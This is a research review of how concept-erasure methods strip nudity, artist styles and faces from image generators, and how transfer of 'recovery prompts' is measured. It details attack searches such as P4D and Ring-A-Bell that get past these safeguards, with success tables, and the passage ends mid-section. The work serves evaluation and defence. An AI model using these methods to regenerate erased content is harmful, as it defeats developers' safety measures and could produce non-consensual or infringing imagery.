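# Transfer of recovery prompts between image generators erased by different methods

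## How concepts are erased from image generators and how transfer is measured

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image generator, or the way it is run, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a living painter's style, a real person's face, or nudity. Generators learn these concepts because developers train them on enormous numbers of captioned images from the web. Retraining from scratch on filtered images is a poor alternative because it takes far more computation and may not remove the concept. Erasure usually takes minutes, whereas *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites 150,000 GPU-hours for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for the unfiltered version 1.4. The generator is called the *base model*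 before the change and an *erased model* after it. Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the base model, and anyone can download its weights.

A *recovery prompt* is a text input that makes an erased model produce the erased concept. Researchers have found many of them, and some also work on models erased with a quite different method. This transfer is puzzling, and it suggests that methods that seem to have little in common leave the same thing intact. To work out what that might be, we need to know which parts of a generator each method affects.

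### From prompt to image

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes Stable Diffusion as having three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A denoiser starts from random noise and removes it gradually over dozens of steps, guided by the text vectors. It works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then expands the result to full size.

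The text gets into the denoiser through layers of *cross-attention*. Each such layer holds two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and multiplies every token's vector $c_i$ by both, which gives a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$. Each location in the half-formed picture supplies a query of its own. With queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key, the layer's output is

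$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that sum to one at each location. A single token's weights across the picture form its attention map. Roughly, a word's key determines where in the picture it has influence, and its value determines what it contributes there.

The denoiser's other layers process the picture without taking the prompt as input. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, one generated from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was present, while self-attention, in which parts of the picture attend to one another, contributed in both cases. So a generator stores a good deal of information about cars outside its cross-attention layers.

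One more piece of machinery matters, because most erasure methods reuse it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a label, by dropping the label at random during training. Text-to-image models do the same with the prompt. At generation time the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

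$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x_t, c) = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\epsilon(x_t, c)$ is the noise the denoiser predicts given prompt $c$, and $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the noise it predicts without a prompt. The bracketed term is the difference between these two predictions. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 amplifies that difference, so the picture follows the prompt more closely. A typical value is 7.5.

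### Erasure by further training

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, takes the guidance bracket and flips its sign. The procedure keeps a frozen copy of the base model and trains a second copy. The copy in training makes partly denoised pictures from the concept's name $c$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in each picture twice, with the name and without it, and the two predictions together give the training target:

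$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t)\big].$$

The loss is the squared distance between the two sides, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full. It uses no outside images. If the prediction without a prompt is unchanged, putting the new prediction into the guidance formula gives $\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t) - \alpha\eta[\ldots]$. A prompt that names the painter now pushes the picture away from the painter's style, and at $\eta = 1$ the push is as strong as the original push toward that style. A larger $\eta$ erases more but also does more damage. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests on nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered recognition accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

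ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him, with little effect on other painters' styles. ESD-u trains only the other layers and also reduces traces of Van Gogh in other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, which often appears in images whose prompts don't mention it. Both versions leave the text encoder unchanged.

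Concept Ablation (CA) starts from the question of what the generator should draw instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, overwrite the target with a broader *anchor concept*: Grumpy Cat becomes any cat, and a Van Gogh painting becomes a painting. Writing $a$ for a prompt with the anchor and $c$ for the same prompt with the target, they minimize the average of

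$$w_t\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, a)\big] - \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c)\,\big\| .$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on the step, and "sg" (stop gradient) means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed and moves only the target's prediction toward it. An extra loss on ordinary anchor images further protects the anchor, which is necessary when erasing "Grumpy Cat" because that phrase contains the word "cat".

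Kumari and colleagues also tried the method on three different sets of weights: the key and value matrices, the target's embedding in the text encoder, and the whole denoiser. When they changed only the embedding, the model drew the erased concept again if its name was slightly misspelled. Changing the key and value matrices made the model robust to the same misspellings. The choice of weights therefore affects which inputs bypass the erasure, even when nobody is searching for such inputs.

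Forget-Me-Not (FMN) specifies no replacement at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, locate the tokens that name the concept and read off those tokens' attention maps. They then train the denoiser to shrink the maps. The loss is simply the sum of squares

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{A} \big\|A^{[c]}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $A^{[c]}$ is the part of an attention map $A$ that belongs to the concept's tokens and the sum runs over all the cross-attention layers. As few as 35 training steps, about 30 seconds, can be enough. Because the attention weights at each location sum to one, whatever the concept loses goes to other tokens, and the result depends heavily on what else the prompt contains.

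### Erasure by formula

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) dispenses with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that a key or a value is just a matrix times a text vector. To erase a concept they look for a new matrix $W$ that sends its vector to the place where the old matrix sent some harmless vector. Let $E$ be the set of concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ the replacement for $c_i$, and $P$ a set of concepts to preserve. The objective is a least-squares problem:

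$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{c_i \in E}\big\|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^{*}\big\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P}\big\|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\big\|^2 .$$

The first sum redirects the erased concepts and the second holds the preserved ones in place. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero yields the solution directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^{*}c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

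The same formula applies to both $W_k$ and $W_v$, and the edit takes under a minute. The replacement can be the word "art" for an artist, and it is the empty prompt for nudity. The inverse on the right exists only if the listed vectors span the space of text vectors, so *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives the objective with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists.

Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists at once with little harm to the model, whose score for agreement between picture and prompt fell from 31.32 to 30.08. At 500 artists, the score fell to 21.06. The objective does not constrain vectors outside the two lists.

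### Erasure during generation

Guidance-based methods leave every weight alone and change the arithmetic of each denoising step. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, adds a third prediction to the usual two, conditioned on a text $s$ that describes the unwanted content. The guided prediction becomes

$$\epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu \cdot \big[\epsilon(x_t, s) - \epsilon(x_t)\big].$$

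The factor $\mu$ acts separately on each element of the picture's compressed form. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unwanted text's prediction by a set threshold or more, and elsewhere it grows with the gap between them, up to a cap. In principle, this leaves the image almost unchanged when the prompt is far from the unwanted content. SLD softens the effect with a warm-up period, which lets the composition form before it intervenes. It also adds a momentum term, which strengthens the correction when it keeps pointing in the same direction.

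Schramowski and colleagues offer SLD in four strengths. They tested each on the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a collection of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote and that tend to produce offensive images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the 796 images above from the same set. The team's detectors flagged 39% of the base model's images, and 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% of SLD's as the strength rose from weak to maximum.

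A *negative prompt* is the blunter tool. It puts the unwanted text where the guidance formula normally has no prompt:

$$\epsilon(x_t, s) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, s)\big].$$

On I2P it reduced the flagged share to 18%, about the same as SLD's medium setting. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off either method. This was the main argument for ESD, which trains the weights themselves to produce a similar effect.

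| Method | Part changed | Part left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention layers of the denoiser | Text encoder; all other layers of the denoiser |
| ESD-u | Denoiser layers outside cross-attention | Text encoder; cross-attention layers |
| CA (usual version) | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Text encoder; all other layers of the denoiser |
| FMN | Denoiser weights, trained through the attention maps | Text encoder |
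| UCE | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Text encoder; all other layers of the denoiser |
| SLD | Guidance formula, at every step after warm-up | All weights |
| Negative prompt | The no-prompt term of the guidance formula | All weights |

Every method in the table leaves the text encoder unchanged, as do the methods used in most transfer tests. The encoder is therefore one of the first possible causes to consider when the same prompt works against several of these methods. Kim and Qi list several other erasure methods that retrain or edit the encoder, and some newer methods also train against recovery prompts.

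These methods are old for the field but still in use. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD, CA and UCE as baselines. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE in its comparisons on newer generators because the formula fits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

### Recovery prompts and transfer tests

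A search for recovery prompts looks for text that an erased model fails to block. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), an early tool of this kind, was built to help developers find problematic prompts before users did. It found variants that got through for around half of the I2P prompts that existing safety mechanisms could originally handle.

Some searches produce a *recovery embedding* instead, a learned vector that no ordinary text expresses and that the experimenter feeds to the text encoder as if it were a word. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) obtained such vectors by textual inversion, a technique that fits a new word vector to example pictures of a concept. In the Forget-Me-Not paper, Zhang and colleagues had already rejected the simplest kind of erasure, deleting the concept's name from the vocabulary, because someone could recover the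 concept by learning a new vector for it. A recovery prompt can be used wherever the generator accepts typed text, while a recovery embedding requires access to the model's internal inputs.

A transfer test tries these inputs on a model other than the one that yielded them. The experimenter searches on a *source model*, which can be an erased model or the base model, and keeps the prompts that succeed there. The same prompts then go unchanged into a *target model*, and a detector decides which of the resulting pictures contain the concept. The *transfer rate* is

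$$T = \frac{\text{recovery prompts that succeed on both source and target}}{\text{recovery prompts that succeed on the source}} .$$

To measure transfer, the experimenter must search for prompts without using the target model. If they use the target's responses or weights to improve the prompts, the test becomes an adaptive search against the target, and a high score shows only that the target is vulnerable to someone who studies it. A fixed prompt set avoids this because its prompts exist before the test begins and every model receives the same ones.

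The transfer rate means little by itself, because erasure is often incomplete. When ESD-u erased churches, it mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings, and an image classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of the pictures, compared with 73.8% for the base model. If a recovery prompt produces a church from such a model, an ordinary prompt may have done the same. The second number, the *no-attack rate* $N$, therefore measures the share of ordinary prompts for the concept that already get past the target's erasure.

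Two invented examples show how much this changes. Suppose 100 recovery prompts reach a target model and 60 succeed, a transfer rate of 60%. If 55 of 100 ordinary prompts also succeed, the recovery prompts gain only five points, and chance alone often produces a larger difference between samples of that size (the standard error is about seven points). Now suppose that on a second target 40 recovery prompts succeed and only 2 ordinary ones do. The transfer rate is lower, but the evidence is far stronger because the gain is 38 points, more than seven standard errors. If we assume that whatever succeeded with ordinary prompts still succeeds with recovery prompts, the share of previously blocked cases that the recovery prompts opened up is $(T - N)/(1 - N)$, or 11% for the first target and 39% for the second.

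Published success rates need the same subtraction. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack success rate that includes prompts that needed no attack. For nudity, the rate was 97.89% against FMN and 76.05% against ESD. The no-attack rates were 88.03% for FMN and 20.42% for ESD, so the search added about ten points against FMN and 56 against ESD. Both searches had access to the model under attack, so they did not test transfer.

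A no-attack rate from one study can't be reused in another, even for the same model. In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the same FMN model from which Zhang, Jia and colleagues had erased nudity. They measured a no-attack rate of 56.0%, compared with the earlier figure of 88.03%. The weights were the same, so the difference must lie in the prompts, the random seeds or the detector's settings. A transfer rate therefore needs a no-attack rate from the same experiment, and preferably the base model's score as well.

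### The detectors and their errors

Nearly all of these rates come from automatic classifiers, which save researchers from checking thousands of images by hand. For nudity, the standard classifier is NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. Q16 covers a wider range of offensive content, such as violence. For artistic style, Zhang and colleagues, in *To Generate or Not?*, trained a 129-class classifier on WikiArt, a collection of paintings, and Han and colleagues reused it. Researchers detect objects with networks trained on the ImageNet photographs, usually ResNet-50 or ResNet-18, and identify celebrities with a face classifier from the company Giphy.

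All of these detectors make errors, sometimes larger than the effects under study. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that their combined Q16 and NudeNet check had a false-positive rate of roughly 9%, about the same as the share of images it flagged under SLD's maximum setting, so most of those flagged images could be harmless. NudeNet also raised false alarms in the ESD experiments, where a manual check found that ESD and SLD had completely removed one class of body part that NudeNet still reported.

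Misses are just as common, which is why the base model's score is needed for comparison. Han and colleagues found that the style classifier recognized Picasso in only 30% of the pictures that the unerased base model made from ordinary Picasso prompts, compared with 100% for Monet. ResNet-50 recognized a cassette player in only 15.6% of the pictures the base model made when prompted for one, so a recovery rate of 15% for that concept may amount to complete recovery.

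Style is the least clear-cut concept to measure, because the result depends on how strict the criterion is. Zhang, Jia and colleagues counted an image as a Van Gogh if a classifier ranked that style first or, under a looser rule, among its top three. For the model erased by CA, with no attack, the rate was 12% under the strict rule and 52% under the looser one. Human judgments of style are also uncertain. In Gandikota and colleagues' study of ESD, 13 participants rated, from one to five, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five genuine works. Pictures that really were by that artist averaged only 3.85.

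Subtracting the no-attack rate helps with some of this. Suppose a detector misses a share $m$ of the pictures that contain the concept and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that do not. If the true rate is $r$, the detector reports $r(1-m) + (1-r)f$, and the difference between two reported rates is

$$(r_1 - r_0)(1 - m - f).$$

The constant part of the error cancels, and what remains understates the true gain. With $m = 0.2$ and $f = 0.09$, a real gain of 40 points would be measured as about 28. This assumes that the detector errs equally often on both sets of pictures, which is not guaranteed. Recovery prompts can be strange strings of words and may produce strange pictures, on which a classifier trained on ordinary photographs or paintings could do better or worse than usual.

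## The first test between erasure methods, in 2023

The first hint that recovery inputs might carry over between models came in August 2023. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* reported that embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced the style in the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. That experiment only tested transfer from erased models to their common base, which is the easiest possible target because nothing has been erased from it. A month later, Chin, Jiang and colleagues tested prompts found on one erased model on models erased by other methods. The main text of the first version of their paper, *Prompting4Debugging*, pools the results for all the prompts. The version published at the ICML conference in 2024 breaks them down by source and target model.

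### What the search matches

The search, P4D for short, uses the base model as a guide to what the erased model should be doing. An ordinary prompt $P$ first makes the base model draw a picture that contains the concept. Chin and colleagues add noise to this picture and give the same noisy version, $x_t$, to both models. The base model receives $P$, the erased model receives a candidate prompt $P^*$, and the search changes $P^*$ to reduce the squared distance between their noise predictions:

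$$\big\|\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t, P) - \epsilon_{\text{erased}}(x_t, P^*)\big\|^2 .$$

If the erased model removes noise under $P^*$ just as the base model does under $P$, the two should produce similar pictures. The search uses only tokens from the encoder's vocabulary, so anyone could type the recovery prompt it produces. One variant, P4D-N, creates a new string of 16 tokens. The other, P4D-K, keeps the original prompt and adds tokens between its words.

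Chin and colleagues tested four erased models. Three of them, ESD and the Strong and Max settings of SLD, were based on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The fourth used negative prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images and has a different text encoder. Any result involving negative prompting therefore reflects a change of base model as well as a change of erasure method.

The transfer tests concerned nudity. Out of 854 I2P prompts, Chin and colleagues kept those for which the base model produced nudity in at least one of three images and the erased model in none. That left 361 starting prompts for ESD, 209 for negative prompting, 204 for SLD-Max and 112 for SLD-Strong. A recovery prompt succeeded if any one of its three images contained nudity. This rule is generous because a prompt that produces nudity a quarter of the time will pass it 58% of the time ($1 - 0.75^3$).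 Most of the successful prompts were more reliable than that. With ten new random seeds each, the 16-token prompts produced nudity 7.4 times on average on ESD, 7.7 times on negative prompting and more than 9.5 times on either SLD setting.

NudeNet screened each image, and people then checked every image it had flagged. They rejected 2% to 8% of the detections for the 16-token prompts, depending on the model, and 16% to 39% for strings of random tokens. In a smaller experiment on French horns, a classifier found horns for 22% of the random strings, but 96% of its detections were wrong, and the corrected success rate was 0.5%.

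### How the search compares with random and shuffled words

The controls were prompts with no optimization at all. Some were 16 random tokens, some were the original prompt with random tokens inserted, and some were the original prompt with its words in a different order. These are the shares of starting prompts that led to nudity, after the human check:

| Prompts tried | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt |
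|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 0.95% | 8.21% | 10.55% | 2.64% |
| Original prompt plus random tokens | 14.13% | 22.94% | 23.12% | 18.24% |
| Original prompt, shuffled | 11.36% | 27.74% | 21.96% | 11.44% |
| P4D-N, guidance on during search | 50.65% (no guidance) | 25.67% | 34.03% | 25.44% |
| P4D-N, guidance off during search | – | 40.98% | 50.25% | 27.93% |
| P4D-K, guidance on during search | 47.19% (no guidance) | 38.69% | 37.84% | 20.36% |
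| P4D-K, guidance off during search | – | 39.11% | 42.79% | 32.46% |

Against ESD, P4D's search clearly worked better than random changes to the prompt. Against SLD-Max with guidance on, the 16-token search did slightly worse than shuffling the words. Against negative prompting, inserting random tokens was nearly as good as P4D-K, at 18.24% compared with 20.36%. A good part of P4D's success against guidance-based erasure seems to come from simply disturbing the prompt.

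In the rows with guidance off, SLD or negative prompting was disabled during the search and enabled again for the test. Chin and colleagues found more recovery prompts this way in every case, although for P4D-K on SLD-Max the gain was under half a point. They call the effect "information obfuscation", by analogy with obfuscated gradients, a term for defenses that make a weakness harder to search for without removing it. They hypothesize that guidance narrows the range of text the search can explore, but they didn't test this directly.

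*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* suggests the opposite. In its experiments, ordinary textual inversion failed against negative prompting and SLD until the guidance was added to the objective. Even then, SLD-Max was the hardest method to circumvent, whereas in the P4D experiments it was about as vulnerable as SLD-Strong to P4D-K with guidance on. Among other differences, textual inversion learns an embedding from example pictures, while P4D picks real tokens to match a noise prediction, and neither paper has an experiment that would reconcile the results. For the transfer tests, Chin and colleagues used prompts from searches on SLD and negative prompting with guidance off, because that setting uncovered more prompts.

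### Which prompts transferred

Each row below covers the 16-token prompts found on one source model, and each column gives the share that worked on one target. The last column is Stable Diffusion with nothing erased.

| Found on | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt | Unerased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 94.90% | 96.94% | 62.24% | 81.12% |
| SLD-Max | 17.78% | 100% | 83.33% | 31.11% | 55.56% |
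| SLD-Strong | 19.30% | 71.93% | 100% | 17.54% | 47.37% |
| Negative prompt | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | 100% | 90.48% |

The 100% entries are guaranteed, since only successful prompts entered the test. The other percentages are exact fractions of 196, 90, 57 and 63 prompts, the numbers of successes before the human check, so the matrix seems to be based on NudeNet's detections alone. This is unlikely to change the overall pattern, because NudeNet's false alarm rate was 8% or less on the source models.

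Almost every prompt found on ESD worked on SLD, but fewer than one in five prompts found on SLD worked on ESD. Sampling error can't explain so large a gap. Of the 90 prompts found on SLD-Max, 16 worked on ESD, a rate with a standard error of four percentage points, while 186 of 196 worked in the opposite direction.

P4D-K showed much the same pattern. Prompts found on ESD worked on SLD-Max 91.06% of the time, on SLD-Strong 93.85% and on negative prompting 55.31%. The gap between the two directions was narrower, though, with 32.56% of the SLD-Max prompts and 25.00% of the SLD-Strong prompts working on ESD. This is likely in part because P4D-K prompts still contain the original request, so some may have worked on ESD because ESD had never blocked that request. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the optimized prompts can include sensitive words associated with the concept, and suggest that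 current models fail to block all such words.

These numbers lack an obvious control, because nobody tested whether random or shuffled prompts that succeeded on one model also worked on the others. The nearest comparison for transfer from SLD-Max to ESD is the success rate on ESD of random 16-token strings (0.95%) or, for P4D-K, of random insertions (14.13%). Transfer rates were higher in both cases, but they cover only prompts that had already succeeded once, while the controls cover every attempt.

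### Why transfer ran mostly one way

The two kinds of source model differed in other ways that could produce the same asymmetry, so the experiment doesn't show that prompts which defeat fine-tuning-based erasure are more general than prompts which defeat guidance.

The simplest of these is the strength of the target. ESD blocked many more prompts than SLD did before any search, and the sizes of the starting sets allow a rough estimate of the missing no-attack rate. All 361 of ESD's starting prompts produced nudity on the base model. Any of them that SLD-Strong also blocked should be among SLD-Strong's own 112 starting prompts, so at least 249 of the 361 (69%) already got past SLD-Strong in their original wording. For SLD-Max, the figure is at least 157 (43%). Compared with these minimums, the transfer rates of 96.94% to SLD-Strong and 94.90% to SLD-Max are gains of at most 28 and 51 points.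 The estimate is crude, because the 196 prompts on which the search succeeded may not be typical of the 361, and it assumes that Chin and colleagues used the same base images to filter for each model. But it suggests that much of the transfer from ESD to SLD-Strong required no recovery prompt.

The searches also ran against different models. The ESD search used the changed weights at every step. With guidance off, SLD is the same as Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the formula above compares the base model with itself, and the original prompt would score zero, the best possible score. The search can only look for other text that the unerased model treats in the same way. SLD affects the results only afterwards, when the experimenters keep the prompts that succeed with guidance on. The two SLD rows in the table are therefore the same search with different starting prompts and a different final selection.

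"From SLD to ESD" is therefore a misleading description of the 17.78%. It is closer to a transfer rate from the base model to ESD, for prompts that also happen to get past SLD. Other searches that never used ESD's weights reached similar levels. Textual inversion on the base model succeeded for 11.91% of ESD's starting prompts, and PEZ, which looks for text that matches a picture according to CLIP, succeeded for 12.47%. These are shares of all attempts, not of earlier successes, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that prompts from SLD are especially likely to fail on ESD.

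The negative-prompt row complicates this account. Chin and colleagues sought those prompts on an unerased model too, Stable Diffusion 2.0, and 41.27% of them worked on ESD, more than twice the share for SLD. Perhaps a model trained on filtered images needs a more forceful prompt before it draws nudity, and forceful prompts transfer better, but no experiment tested that. The row does show that the division between fine-tuning and guidance does not decide the outcome. Negative prompting uses guidance, as SLD does, yet it was about as difficult a target as ESD, an oddity that Chin and colleagues point out.

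Searching for prompts with guidance on and then testing them on ESD would have distinguished between these explanations. Chin and colleagues ran that search, and the controls table includes its success rates, but they did not report how the prompts transferred.

There is also the question of why a prompt sought on an unguarded model should get past guidance at all. For negative prompting, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, give a good answer, which they call guidance collapse. Negative prompting starts from the prediction for the unwanted text, $s$, and moves away from it in proportion to how far the prediction for the user's prompt, $c$, differs. The distance between the guided prediction, $\tilde\epsilon$, and the prediction for the unwanted text is therefore

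$$\big\|\tilde\epsilon - \epsilon(x_t, s)\big\| = \alpha\,\big\|\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, s)\big\| .$$

The push away from the unwanted content depends entirely on the difference between the two predictions. If a prompt, however it is worded, makes the denoiser behave as the unwanted text would, the difference shrinks toward zero and negative prompting returns the prediction for the unwanted text. Jain and colleagues measured the difference during generation, and it fell below 1.0 in 39% of cases with recovery prompts from another search, compared with 10% with harmless prompts. P4D's objective favors prompts that shrink this difference, because it matches the noise prediction for a prompt that produced nudity. P4D can find them without using any information about the guidance.

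### The prompts that failed on the unerased model

In the last column of the matrix, nearly half of the prompts found for SLD-Max, and more than half of those found for SLD-Strong, produced no nudity on ordinary Stable Diffusion. In P4D-K, exactly half failed for both. This is puzzling because the search had run on ordinary Stable Diffusion, and SLD is the same model with an extra term that steers images away from nudity. Prompts found on ESD show a milder form of the same pattern, working more often on SLD-Strong (96.94%) than on ordinary Stable Diffusion (81.12%).

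Chin and colleagues don't explain this, remarking only that their prompts threaten the standard model as well as the protected ones. False detections are too rare to account for it, at 8% for SLD-Max and 2% for SLD-Strong. Luck with the random seed doesn't explain it either, since these prompts worked on SLD for nearly every new seed. The way the search picks its final prompt may have contributed. At intervals, it compares the current candidate's picture with the original and keeps the best candidate so far. If the search made those pictures with SLD's guidance on, it would favor prompts that depend on the guidance to give the right image. SLD-Max can change the content of an image completely, as *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* notes, so such prompts could exist.

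The last column may simply come from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which would fit all four rows rather well. The negative-prompt searches ran on version 2.0, and their prompts score highest, at 90.48%. The SLD searches ran on version 1.4, so their prompts would have been tested on a different base model, with less nudity in its training data. However, the description of the experiment says that the standard model was version 1.4, so this is only a guess. Until someone repeats the test, the column is weak evidence about what recovery prompts do to an unerased model.

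### Prompts that worked on all four models

Chin and colleagues next pooled the successful prompts from all four sources and tested them all on each model. Of the 405 distinct 16-token prompts, 37.28% (about 150) worked on all four models, as did 31.93% (about 120) of the 384 from P4D-K. These "universal" prompts became a public dataset, and Chin and colleagues also tried the P4D-K ones on commercial services.

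The shares are based only on prompts that had already succeeded on at least one of the four models and leave out every failed search, so they don't measure the chance that a recovery prompt will work on all four. The four starting sets together required 886 searches. Universal prompts amount to 17% of that total for the 16-token variant and 14% for P4D-K.

Selection affects the pooled results for individual models even more. The collection's 61.23% success rate on ESD comes from the same data as the low transfer rates in the matrix, but it also counts the prompts that were selected because they had worked on ESD. These make up 196 of the 406 prompts in the four source sets, which together contain one more prompt than the pool. Of the other 210, 53 worked on ESD, or 25%.

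| Target | Success rate in the whole pool | Without the target's own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 61.23% | 25% |
| SLD-Max | 89.14% | 86% |
| SLD-Strong | 90.37% | 89% |
| Negative prompt | 54.81% | 47% |

At least 99 of the 151 universal 16-token prompts also came from the search on ESD. A universal prompt has to work on every model, and the matrix shows that at most 52 prompts from the other sources could have done so: 16 from SLD-Max and 26 from negative prompting, limited by how many worked on ESD, and 10 from SLD-Strong, limited by how many worked on negative prompting. The universal share would probably have been lower if Chin and colleagues had started with equal numbers of prompts for each model.

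### A later run of the same prompts

The universal prompts are public, so other researchers can use them as a fixed prompt set. Jain and colleagues did so, and their percentages match a set of 151 prompts. In the original experiment, every one of these prompts had worked on ESD, both SLD settings and negative prompting. In the later run, they worked 49.01% of the time on SLD-Strong, 35.76% on SLD-Max, 24.00% on negative prompting and 9.27% on ESD. The unerased version 1.4 produced nudity for 98.7% of them, so the prompts themselves still worked and the detector could still recognize nudity.

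The discrepancy is very large. Counting one image per prompt instead of any of three would lower the rates, but probably not by this much, since the original seed test implies that a single image on ESD should succeed about 74% of the time. More likely causes are a different copy of ESD, which comes in several versions, and different NudeNet settings. For negative prompting, the base model and the text of the negative prompt may also have changed. Whatever the cause, a transfer rate measured on one copy of an erased model evidently need not hold for another copy with the same name.

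Jain and colleagues also included methods that the 2023 experiment had left out. The prompts worked on UCE 29.93% of the time and on CA 10.60%, although no search had used either model. For comparison, ordinary I2P prompts produced nudity 17.8% of the time on the unerased model, 0.87% on UCE, 1.04% on CA and 2.87% on ESD. Relative to the unerased model, UCE produced about 5% as much nudity from ordinary prompts and 30% as much from P4D's. The share rose from 6% to 11% for CA and fell from 16% to 9% for ESD. These ratios are only a rough guide because the two sets of prompts differ in many ways, but they suggest that P4D's prompts transfer to closed-form erasure and not to this copy of ESD, even though most of them were found on ESD.

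Later papers also use the name P4D for a different kind of test. *DSS* (2026) ran the search afresh against each erasure method, starting from the same 100 I2P prompts each time. This search is adaptive, so its success rates can't be compared with those from the released prompts.

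## Prompts made without the target model

P4D needed an image generator for every search, either the erased model itself or, for SLD and negative prompting, the unerased model underneath. In October 2023, a month after P4D appeared, two papers tested prompts on models that were not used in the search. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, found prompts using only a text encoder and tested them on unerased Stable Diffusion and seven erased configurations. Zhang and colleagues, in *To Generate or Not?*, found prompts on an ESD model and tested them on other versions of Stable Diffusion, with and without erasure by FMN.

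### A concept as a direction in the text encoder

Ring-A-Bell starts from pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as a landscape described with and without Van Gogh's name. If $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i$ the sentence with the concept and $P_i'$ its partner without it, the concept's vector is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i) - f(P_i')\big].$$

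Subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences share, and averaging reduces the influence of any one pair's wording. The result is roughly the direction in which a prompt's encoding moves when someone adds the concept to it. Ring-A-Bell adds a multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the encoding of an ordinary prompt and looks for real tokens whose encoding comes close to the sum. The method uses no images. Hsu and colleagues reason that erasure breaks the link between a concept and its usual words but leaves other associations between text and concept in place.

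These tests have no source model, so they have no transfer rate in the strict sense. The percentages are shares of all the prompts, including those that failed, which avoids the selection that inflated P4D's pooled results. The target models may still have influenced the prompt set slightly, because Hsu and colleagues tried four prompt lengths for nudity and used the one that scored highest on ESD for their main results. Success rates on ESD ranged from 14.74% to 35.79% across the four lengths.

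### Nudity on seven erased configurations

The test began with 95 I2P prompts that tend to produce nudity. Each model made one image per prompt, and an image counted only if NudeNet detected one of four kinds of exposed body part. As a control, Hsu and colleagues ran QF-Attack, an earlier method that also works through the text encoder. It appends a few characters to a prompt to cancel an idea such as clothing.

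| Model | Ordinary prompts | QF-Attack | Ring-A-Bell | Gain over ordinary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 52.63% | 51.58% | 93.68% | 41 |
| ESD | 12.63% | 6.32% | 35.79% | 23 |
| SLD-Max | 2.11% | 9.47% | 42.11% | 40 |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63% | 13.68% | 61.05% | 48 |
| SLD-Medium | 30.53% | 28.42% | 91.58% | 61 |
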